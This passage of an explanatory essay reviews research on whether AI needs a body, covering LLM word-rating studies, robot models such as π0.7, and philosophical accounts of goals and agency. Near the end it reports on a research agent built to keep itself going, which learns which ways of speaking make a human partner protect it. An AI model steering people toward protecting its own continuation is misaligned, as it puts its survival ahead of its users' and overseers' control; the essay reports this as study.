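Language models lack that foundation, so they are a more extreme test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of words with ratings from two large surveys of people. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are and how easy they are to picture. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through six senses (including interoception, the sense of the body's internal state) and through actions of five body parts. The comparison used 4,442 words that appear in both surveys, and all 5,553 Glasgow words for the seven qualities that don't concern a particular sense or movement.

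The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, all now several generations old. Each rated the words four times, following nearly the same instructions as the human participants. Xu's team changed the questions to ask how much human beings experience something by smelling it or moving a leg, because questions about the model's own experience produced replies that it had no body.

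They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if a model puts the words in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave these figures in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study:

| What the ratings are about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (good or bad) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
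| Imageability (easy or hard to imagine) | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Using the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 other qualities | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 senses and body parts | 0.35 | 0.57 |

("Other qualities" are those from the Glasgow survey, including valence and imageability.)

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as much as those people agreed among themselves. GPT-4 did so on all seven non-sensorimotor qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models did so on none of the senses or body parts.

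A further analysis combined all the ratings in a domain to map how similar words are to one another. If people rate pasta and roses similarly for smell but differently for taste and touch, pasta will be closer to noodles than to roses on the map. The two OpenAI models' sensory maps matched people's almost as well as their non-sensorimotor maps did, but their movement maps matched much worse. The Google models' sensory and movement maps were about equally poor matches.

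Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is harder. People may write less about how they move than about how things look, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second reason supports the weak claim, and the ratings don't show which is correct. The question put to the models also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because someone who has never smelled a durian can still report that it smells strong to other people. A good rating doesn't show that a model has the same concept as a person, and a bad one may only show that the model is poor at estimating what people would answer.

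### Did pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images made the difference, the newer models should have improved most on the qualities most closely tied to vision. Xu's team used the human ratings to measure how strongly each quality correlated with vision, from 0.69 for imageability to 0.01 for taste. The strength of this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Touch improved along with vision, which suggests that a model might learn something about how things feel from pictures.

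Other explanations are possible, because the companies changed much besides the images between these models and disclosed little about those changes. GPT-3.5 also had the most room to improve where it had done worst, such as on seeing and imageability. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4.

Newer results suggest that images matter even less. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, using a different human survey and a different measure of correlation. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. On sensory qualities, several models scored above 0.85. Size made a large difference here. A small Llama model scored −0.16 and a large one from the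 same family scored 0.73, although both process only text. Qwen3 8B, also text-only, scored 0.81, while a version of similar size that can process images scored 0.30. The two Qwen models may differ in other ways, but a model doesn't need pictures to give humanlike ratings of how things look, sound or taste.

The models remained weak on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on sensory qualities but only 0.12 on self-motion, the one quality in the survey that concerned movement. Larger models were not reliably better at self-motion. The highest score, 0.69, came from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model that did badly on sensory qualities. None of the models had a body, which might explain why none did very well on self-motion but can't explain why their scores differed so much.

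A model can also improve its ratings without getting a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, which can process images but whose ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They trained it on human ratings of other words, and the similarity between its overall map of English words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised it to 0.58 and even improved the model's map for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

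The training signal came from people with bodies, so an enactivist could say that the model relied on their experience. What it learned was also fairly narrow, since training it on sensory information in a question-and-answer format improved its ratings much less. Still, if training on people's ratings of about 2,400 words can close much of the gap, a model's poor ratings are weak evidence that a system without a body can't acquire a concept. Models trained on a child's view of the world or on robot data would test more directly what sensing and moving add.

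### Justice, art and other things nobody can kick

Abstract concepts are a long-standing problem for theories like Barsalou's, because it is harder to say which experiences someone might replay to understand "justice" than to understand "kick". Barsalou admits that researchers understand little about abstract concepts, though he thinks theories based on amodal symbols have done no better. The usual answer is that people draw on situations and feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues give the example of art, which might bring to mind a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Whether a concept is abstract also depends on the person, since colour is an abstract idea for someone born blind.

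Chlapanis and colleagues tested this by repeating, with 21 models, an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. Each model listed four things for each of 293 nouns, and another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. They also differed from people in which nouns prompted which kinds of answer. The highest correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models resembled one another much more closely than they resembled people, and larger models were no more humanlike.

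This looks like good evidence for the weak claim, because Barsalou's theory implies that a system without feelings would draw less on emotion when thinking about art or justice. But the models did much better when asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion or morality. On the 93 words in both experiments, they reached 78% of the human level when rating the words and 32% when freely listing their properties. So they have much of the information but don't bring it up as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two Gemma models that tracked human ratings, and strengthening the feature for inner states made the smaller model list more emotional properties.

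In a second listing experiment, models were closer to people on concrete words, where the best correlation was 0.53, than on abstract ones, where it was 0.37. The human level was about 0.92 for both. A simple version of the weak claim would predict the opposite, because the meanings of concrete words seem to depend most on the senses. Training models to answer questions may explain part of the gap between models and people. Models that had only learned to predict text were moderately closer to people than those with further training, though they had no body either.

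## What changes when a network gets a camera or a robot body?

Engineers connect language models to cameras and robots in three main ways, which differ in how much of the sensorimotor loop they complete. In this loop, a system's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves.

A *multimodal language model* takes in images as well as text. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) calls such models the next generation of language models and lists captioning images and video among their abilities. Given a photograph of a kitchen, such a model might answer that the cup is behind the kettle. This roughly meets Harnad's modest starting requirement of a fixed camera and someone to name what it shows. But the answer doesn't move the camera, so the model gets no practice at looking round the kettle to find out what is behind it.

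In another design, a language model issues commands to a separate robot controller, as in SayCan. Suppose somebody asks the robot to clean up a spill. The language model scores how relevant each of the robot's skills is, and a second network estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. The system multiplies the two scores and picks the skill with the highest product. If "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for relevance but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is within reach, its product is 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.4 and 0.9, for a product of 0.36, so the robot goes looking for one. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language model only arranges skills that already exist. The whole machine has a sensorimotor loop, but the language model takes no part in controlling how the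 hand closes on the sponge.

A *vision-language-action model* is a single system that takes in images, an instruction and the robot's body position, and produces movements. It is trained on all of these together, so movement data can change the weights that process words.

Real robots often mix the designs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with a 96% success rate, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The company didn't disclose the number of trials. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid on which an earlier Gemini model sets the angles of the arms and hands but gives the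 legs only a speed and a direction. A separate network, which learned by trial and error, keeps the robot balanced.

### Inside π0.7

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give a detailed account of a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Suppose a robot running it has to clean a kitchen:

1. A language model with the same design as π0.7 turns "clean the kitchen" into a smaller step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also supply this step.
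2. An image generator can then produce pictures of what the robot's cameras should show in the near future, perhaps with the gripper round the handle and the door ajar.
3. π0.7 takes in views from up to four cameras, each with up to six frames a second apart, along with the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives the goal pictures and a line of text that gives the task, the current step, and the speed and quality wanted.
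4. It produces the next 50 movement commands. Most of the robots carry out 50 a second, so this is one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the network then computes new ones from what the cameras show.

π0.7 has about 5 billion weights. Most of them come from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the "action expert", produces the movements. It can't simply output the average of the movements in its training data. If half the operators grasped a cup from the left and half from the right, the average would send the gripper into the middle of the cup. The action expert instead starts from random numbers and repeatedly shifts them towards a plausible movement. Suppose the random starting value for one joint is −0.4 and a plausible command is 0.6. In the ideal case, the network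 computes a shift of 1.0 and applies it in five steps of 0.2. A different random start may lead to the other grasp.

The training data include recordings from many kinds of robot. People guided some of the movements by remote control, and earlier versions of the model produced others. Ai and colleagues added videos people filmed from their own viewpoint while doing tasks, as well as images and text from the web. Training on the robot data makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movements when given the recorded images and instructions, much as training a language model makes it more likely to produce the next token in a text. Some recordings show failures, so annotators scored the recordings' quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes. When the robot is running, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

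### A shirt and an air fryer

π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks it has trained on. The rate is between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

In the most informative test, Ai and colleagues had the model fold a shirt using a robot with two long, heavy arms. All the laundry data came from other robots, mostly small ones with two much shorter and lighter arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time, and ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the large robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Operators of the small robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large robot, the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. It had therefore learned something about folding that doesn't depend on copying one body's movements. This counts against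 a narrow reading of the conceptualization thesis, on which each body would need its own concept of folding. However, every robot involved had arms and grippers.

The robot needed help with longer unfamiliar tasks. At first, it could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer only when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then trained a language model on those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. They had collected no robot data for this task, but similar appliances appeared elsewhere in the training data. They acknowledge that with so much data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

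### Does seeing help a network learn words?

A robot's success at folding shirts is weak evidence about whether it learned what "shirt" means by seeing or moving. To find out, researchers need to train networks that differ in what they see or do and then compare what the networks have learned.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake, 2024) tested how much a network could learn from one child's view of the world. The researchers used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to give a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similar vectors, and to give mismatched frames and words less similar ones. If "ball" is often spoken when a ball is in view, the vectors for the word and the image should become more similar. In a test with one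 word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of frames and words used in training, accuracy fell almost to chance. On pictures of isolated objects from elsewhere, the original network's accuracy was about 35%.

So a network can link some words to the look of things without moving. This is evidence against the strong view that word learning must start with a learner's own actions. But the network benefited from the child's exploration. He had moved the camera, turned towards things and picked them up, and his parents often talked about what he was attending to. In a 2025 follow-up, Vong and Lake used more than 500 hours of video from three children and found that networks trained on each child's recordings could learn such links, so the first result wasn't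 peculiar to one child.

Neither experiment shows that seeing is better than reading. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024) compared networks trained with and without images on different amounts of text. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when the networks had little text, and in some cases the benefit disappeared when the networks could also learn from how words occur together. This fits the finding that some text-only models rate the sensory qualities of words in a humanlike way. Sight may still matter more to children, who hear far fewer words than a language model processes.

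*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Change It* (Qin et al., 2025) compares language models with versions of the same models further trained on images. The models answered text-only questions, such as whether a scene described as having a dog in it contains an animal. The versions trained on images often did better, but further tests found no significant difference in the models' knowledge of which things are kinds of which. Training on images seems to have helped them use knowledge they already had from text, such as that a dog is an animal.

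The effects of acting are harder to isolate than the effects of seeing. A fair test would resemble Held and Hein's carousel, with two networks that receive the same images while only one of them chooses the movements. Ai and colleagues instead removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained the model, then did the same with a random 20%. The model without the varied tasks did much worse than the other on short unfamiliar tasks. A robot model therefore gains more from varied activity than from the same amount of repetitive activity. But the test measured skill at tasks such as scooping rice, so it doesn't show that the model learned more about the word "rice".

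### Which part understood "soup"?

In another of Ai and colleagues' tests, the robot had to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 did better at such requests than earlier models, and better still with generated goal pictures. These results don't establish that the robot's experience of handling spoons grounded its words. Gemma 3 may have learned from the web that people eat soup with spoons. The image generator, which got much of its knowledge from web images and video, may have picked out the spoon by drawing it in the gripper. Or π0.7 may just be better at grasping whatever it selects.

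Guo and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language and showed that this problem is widespread. A success rate measures the whole system, so it can rise because of better vision, more robot data or a better controller, with no change in what any word is connected to. In CogACT, for example, researchers kept the part that handles vision and language fixed and replaced only the part that generates movements, and the success rate changed substantially. Someone who compared only the final scores could have mistaken this for better understanding of the instructions.

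Inspecting the sentences a robot produces along the way doesn't help either. Statler, for example, keeps a written description of the robot's surroundings and may update it as if an attempted action had succeeded, without checking. If the robot drops a cup it was putting on a shelf, the description may still place the cup on the shelf. Guo and colleagues therefore ask separately whether such a description matches the scene and whether anything the robot does depends on it. These questions are close to Harding's tests for representation, but now the description can be checked against the robot's surroundings.

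A researcher can isolate the role of language by changing only the words. Ai and colleagues came close to this. In their data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so a model could do well by ignoring the instruction and repeating what robots usually do. When they asked for the reverse, π0.7 succeeded much more often than earlier models, so the words must have influenced its movements. In a similar test, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of the usual direction, the goal pictures were critical to success, which means much of the credit belongs to the image generator.

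Guo and colleagues found that 85 of the 105 papers included a comparison that separated the claimed role of language from its main rival explanation. Most researchers test the part they are writing about, but it is a mistake to treat the result as an explanation of the whole robot's success. Only 30 papers traced an observed outcome to a revision that changed what the agent did next. These figures describe the reviewed papers, not the whole field. One author did most of the classifying, and no one independently checked how often a second person would agree.

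### Learning from recordings

Even if researchers could trace a robot's success to a particular part, that part might have learned things in the wrong order. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that robot models learn in the opposite order from people. A child handles and breaks things before learning the word "fragile", so the word describes something the child already knows. Developers usually start with a model trained on language and add images and movement later.

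Their second complaint is that the training is passive, because people, rather than the network, choose the data. Animals seek out experiences that will teach them something. Suppose a cup is in one of two closed boxes, and a robot assigns equal probability to each. Opening either box would reveal where the cup is, a gain of one bit of information, while looking again at the closed lids would add none. A curious system would open a box even if nobody had asked for the cup. π0.7 has no such drive, and it can't get information from recordings that nobody thought to capture when making them.

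Pezzulo and colleagues also describe abilities that depend on circuits that are partly formed before an animal has any experience. Some of the brain activity that rats use for navigation appears before they have explored anywhere, and movement then calibrates it to the world. Many animals send a copy of each motor command to their senses, which lets them cancel out the effects of their own movements and notice what else has changed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes the related criticism that today's large models lack the brain's many loops between sensing and moving, which run at different speeds.

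This is good evidence about how animals learn, but much weaker evidence that a machine has to learn the same way. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves consider it unclear whether passive training will reach a limit, and they allow that active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some things, such as space. The usual order of training isn't fixed either. *ALV* (2026) trains a humanoid's network on movement first, then language, then vision, because recordings that combine whole-body movement with language and images are scarce.

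One reply builds on Coelho Mollo and Millière's point that training on perception and movement together keeps inner states that help a system act successfully. If the demand is that a network's states depend on how sensing and moving fit together, such training seems to meet it.

The details of π0.7 partly support this. Given a goal picture, the network has to work out which movement leads from the current view to the desired one, which requires some grasp of how movements change what the cameras show. O'Regan and Noë credited even a working missile with mastery of such changes, so π0.7 should qualify by their standard. π0.7 also uses goal pictures to move towards a state of the kitchen that doesn't exist yet, which Brooks's Allen, with its layers of reflexes, could not do.

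But most of π0.7's training doesn't select states for successful action so directly. The network learns to reproduce recorded movements, and training measures its errors by how far its output differs from the recording, not by whether the robot spills rice or drops a cup. When the robot runs, its actions change what it senses next, but it learns mostly from recordings, which its actions can't change. This makes π0.7 similar to the kitten that rode on the carousel, except that π0.7 also receives a record of the commands that produced the movement. Success influences training through the annotators' scores and through recordings of an earlier model, π*0.6, that had learned by trial and error. A state in π0.7 that tracks where the cup's handle is may well exist because of successful grasps, but π0.7 didn't perform many of those grasps itself.

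More practice would weaken the objection about passivity. *CLIFT* adapts its Gemini model through repeated rounds of closed-loop training, and developers could let robots learn more from their own attempts. On that humanoid, the network that follows instructions outputs 1.6 seconds of movement before it processes new camera images, and the balance controller makes quick corrections in between. Only the slower of these two feedback loops involves words.

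Pezzulo and colleagues think networks also lack their own standard of success, which practice wouldn't supply. They argue that an animal's standard comes from the animal, because it judges outcomes by their effects on hunger, temperature and other conditions of its body. When π0.7 folds a shirt, the standard is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gave to other folded shirts.

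## Does having a goal require a body?

A robot running π0.7 works towards the results shown in its goal pictures, but it is no worse off if the shirt it is folding ends up in a heap. Whether it has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and people who disagree about whether goals require bodies often use the word differently.

Four accounts cover most of the disagreement. We can see how they differ by applying them to the same cases: a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a chess program, and a language-model agent (a language model connected to tools and a memory so it can carry out multi-step tasks).

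### Steering by error

Scientists had long distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purpose in a way that avoids this. Its example is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, responding to its error (the difference between its present state and the goal state) in a way that reduces it. The error exists in the present, so the future hit doesn't have to cause the steering.

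On this account, a machine can have a purpose distinct from its owner's. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock doesn't move towards any final condition, and a gun hits its target only if somebody aims it. But the torpedo has its steering built in. Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with the movements of patients who have a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more as they bring a glass of water towards their mouths, until the water spills.

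By this standard a thermostat has a purpose, because it switches the heating on or off according to the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. A bacterium should qualify, since one of the paper's examples of feedback is an amoeba that follows whatever source it reacts to. The paper doesn't discuss chess, but a chess program responds to each move by looking for a position closer to a win. A language-model agent qualifies if it checks its results, for instance by running the code it has written, reading the error messages and fixing the faults. A body matters here only as a way to receive signals and have effects, and a network connection allows both.

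The definition fails in some borderline cases. Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies its own energy. This rules out a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but it also rules out a soaring bird, whose flight they class as passive because the energy comes from outside. They also think attaining a goal requires some signal from it. A prospector who spends years digging where there is no gold gets no such signal, but she still has the goal of finding it.

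### Making sense of behaviour

Daniel Dennett's account covers the prospector because it doesn't require the gold to exist. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. We can predict where the prospector will dig by asking what makes sense for someone who wants gold and believes it is there. Dennett's standard example of such a machine is a chess computer. Nobody can follow all its calculations during a game, but an opponent can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win.

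This may count too many things as having goals, since we can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C and believes that it is colder. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain that interpretationists like Dennett also require that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Attributing them to a thermostat hardly helps, because anyone who knows the setting can already predict what it will do. A bacterium is an intermediate case, because "it wants sugar" is a useful summary of its behaviour, but a few facts about how it swims would explain that behaviour nearly as well.

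Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents can have desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent in the town has a written backstory and a growing record of what it has observed. A language model scores these observations for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other agent in the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. It is hard to explain why it had all these conversations without mentioning its goal of holding a party.

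The agent also fits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On some other theories, desiring something requires a disposition to take pleasure in it, so a system that has no experiences has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this requirement implausible because someone could be moved to act purely by duty, without any pleasure.

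A critic might compare the Smallville agent to a character in a novel. Readers can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do from his goals, but Holmes doesn't exist, so no one actually has those goals. The comparison seems fair for the agent's backstory, which a programmer wrote and a language model continues. But a novelist decides whether Holmes succeeds, whereas the agent's plans have effects in the town, and the other residents' replies change what it does next.

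### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as if that were its goal, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would behave no differently and water would get past.

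Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and on the other side with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

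and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only a tenth of the time. Choosing right then succeeds with a probability of (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30, so a mouse that is after the cheese should switch to the left once it has learned about the change over repeated trials. It should also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that goes right whatever happens isn't after the cheese.

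A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process would produce a different network if actions had different effects, but the finished network, with its weights frozen, generally wouldn't adapt.

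They don't discuss bacteria, which seem to belong with the thermostat. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards it, although natural selection might change what its descendants do. A chess program that searches ahead would choose different moves if somebody gave it new rules. A language-model agent can often adapt without retraining if a user tells it, for example, that a command now deletes files instead of saving them.

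The philosopher Patrick Butlin is more willing to attribute agency to finished networks. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023), he argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The two views nearly agree about systems that search ahead, since such a system can change its plans when its model changes.

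Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables a researcher includes in the model. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using reward predictions from a "critic". A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser model contains a single agent that pursues reward. Both models are accurate. An engineer checking a system for safety can accept this, but it means that the observer helps decide what the agent is.

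### Keeping oneself going

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, argued that an agent has to draw its own boundary. If it took an observer to make something an individual, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. They propose three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient:

- *Individuality.* The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
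- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver brought the fall about.
- *Normativity.* The system regulates these exchanges according to norms of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person but don't serve any norm of hers, so they aren't actions.

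A kitten whose mother is warming it meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the mother regulates the kitten's temperature. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, because it produces its own membrane, does its own swimming, and has to keep itself going, which makes sugar good for it. Barandiaran and colleagues call this precariousness, meaning that a system will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps it going.

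A thermostat presumably doesn't qualify as an agent, since its continued existence doesn't depend on the room's temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only optimize a function somebody else has fixed, which should rule out ordinary chess programs. They would count a soaring bird as an agent because small movements of its wings are enough to regulate how the wind carries it.

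Here are the verdicts of the four accounts, including those that extend an account to a case its authors don't discuss:

| What a goal requires | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks its results |
| Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain best | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Adapting when actions have different effects | No | No | Yes, if it searches ahead | Often |
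| Keeping oneself going | No | Yes | No | No |

### The argument for a body

Only the fourth account gives much support to the claim that goals require a body. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a goal, a system needs norms of its own, by which it can succeed or fail whatever an observer thinks.
2. Such norms come only from having to keep oneself going.
3. Only living bodies, and perhaps artificial ones that are precarious in a similar way, have to keep themselves going.
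4. Therefore, only systems with such bodies have goals.

The first premise has some appeal. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics, so the standard for success and failure must come from somewhere else, and when a thermostat lets a room get cold, it seems to fail only by its owner's standard. But the regress argument doesn't prove the premise, because it shows at most that some individuals must exist independently of any observer. People could be those individuals, and thermostats could still have goals in a sense that depends on people.

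The second premise seems too strong. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and many salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. Both animals appear to be pursuing something other than their own continued existence. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that don't come from biological survival, because habits can also form a self-sustaining network, which lasts only as long as its owner keeps acting on them. A novelist who ruins her health to finish a book might be sustaining herself as a novelist. This reply works better for novelists than for salmon. It also casts doubt on the third premise, because a network of habits isn't a body, even if human habits need one.

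Barandiaran and colleagues don't accept the third premise if it means that only living things qualify, because they think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* also notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive. It argues that this approach, unlike the traditional one based on intentions, can show that some systems that merely include people are autonomous agents. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still bases agency on self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, which need a continual supply of energy to hold together. A running computer also needs a continual supply of energy, but it normally does nothing to secure it.

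### Why language models fail the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models. They accept that if thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that these models are agents. But they think this view is too liberal, because not every output is an action. Someone blown towards a bicycle by the wind, for example, isn't acting as they would be if they reached for it.

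They find that language models fail the condition of individuality, since people build and maintain them. It isn't even clear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The models also fail on normativity, because an external error measure shaped them in training and they don't risk falling apart if they act badly.

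The evidence on asymmetry is mixed. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no trace of the exchange afterwards except the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. But the model's output becomes part of its next input, and when developers add memory, planning and tools, the model can do more to shape the situation it faces next.

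Their evidence on normativity is uneven. They say that language models notice their mistakes only when someone prompts them to look. But they also report that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. If normativity only required noticing one's own errors, these models would at least sometimes meet the requirement. The better argument is that errors have no consequences for the model.

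Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They say its behaviour has the structure of purpose because it learned from writing that expresses people's purposes, and that further training keeps it within bounds that people find sensible. They concede a good deal here, because someone predicting what a language-model agent will do next can still treat it as having goals, and nothing in their argument suggests that the predictions will be worse.

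### An agent that can die

If artificial systems lack precariousness, engineers can try to add it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, start from Birhane and McGann's view that language requires a body, participation in a shared activity, and something at risk. They turn these into conditions that an artificial system could meet. For example, they define a body, which can be simulated, as a continuing state that limits what the agent can perceive and do and that carries the consequences of its actions forward.

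They then built an "Embodied Mortal Agent", which tracks its health and its remaining useful life. It learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it, and it chooses its words by how the partner's likely response would affect those two quantities. The design builds on homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning, in which an action earns a reward by bringing the agent's internal state closer to an ideal value. In a simple version with an ideal energy level of 100, going from 60 to 75 earns 15 points, because the gap shrinks from 40 to 25. Going from 90 to 75 loses 15 points, so the reward for reaching a given energy level depends on the agent's previous level.

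When damage carried over from one encounter to the next, the agent's choice of words affected its chances of continuing. When Chen and Chen reset its body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected those chances. They conclude that the agent meets all their conditions, as do six systems that other researchers built. In one of these, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents each lose power every turn and shut down permanently if they run out. Chatbots that keep no record of earlier conversations meet none of the conditions. Personal assistants with a lasting memory meet only the one about participation, and robots that carry out tasks meet only the one about bodies.

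It is debatable whether this is precariousness or only a simulation of it. In DECIDE-SIM, an agent loses power because the program subtracts it. If a programmer deleted that instruction, the agent would carry on indefinitely, but nobody can remove a bacterium's need for its membrane. The language model behind the agents also remains intact when one of them "dies". Chen and Chen could reply that the organization of the parts matters, not their material, which is also Thompson's view. But it is unclear whether simulated organization is enough. A simulated calculator really does add, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The proposal works only if self-maintenance is like addition, in that simulating the process also carries it out.

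### The argument against a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system can have goals, and intelligence in general, without any physical presence. They define intelligence as having four properties and consider what each one needs:

- *Motivation* requires knowledge of the current state and a desired one, and a ranking of states as better or worse. Symbols alone don't provide such a ranking, so it has to come from grounding.
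- *Prediction* requires neither grounding nor a body, as language models show.
- *Understanding causes* requires interaction. The system has to act and find out what changes, but it can do this in a digital environment with consistent rules.
- *Learning from experience* requires a ranking of states and a way to reach better ones. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, without bodies.

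They then imagine a language-model agent whose goal is to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or small programs, work out which activity pays best, and do more of it. A person would help with bank transfers and with websites that block bots, but only by following the agent's instructions.

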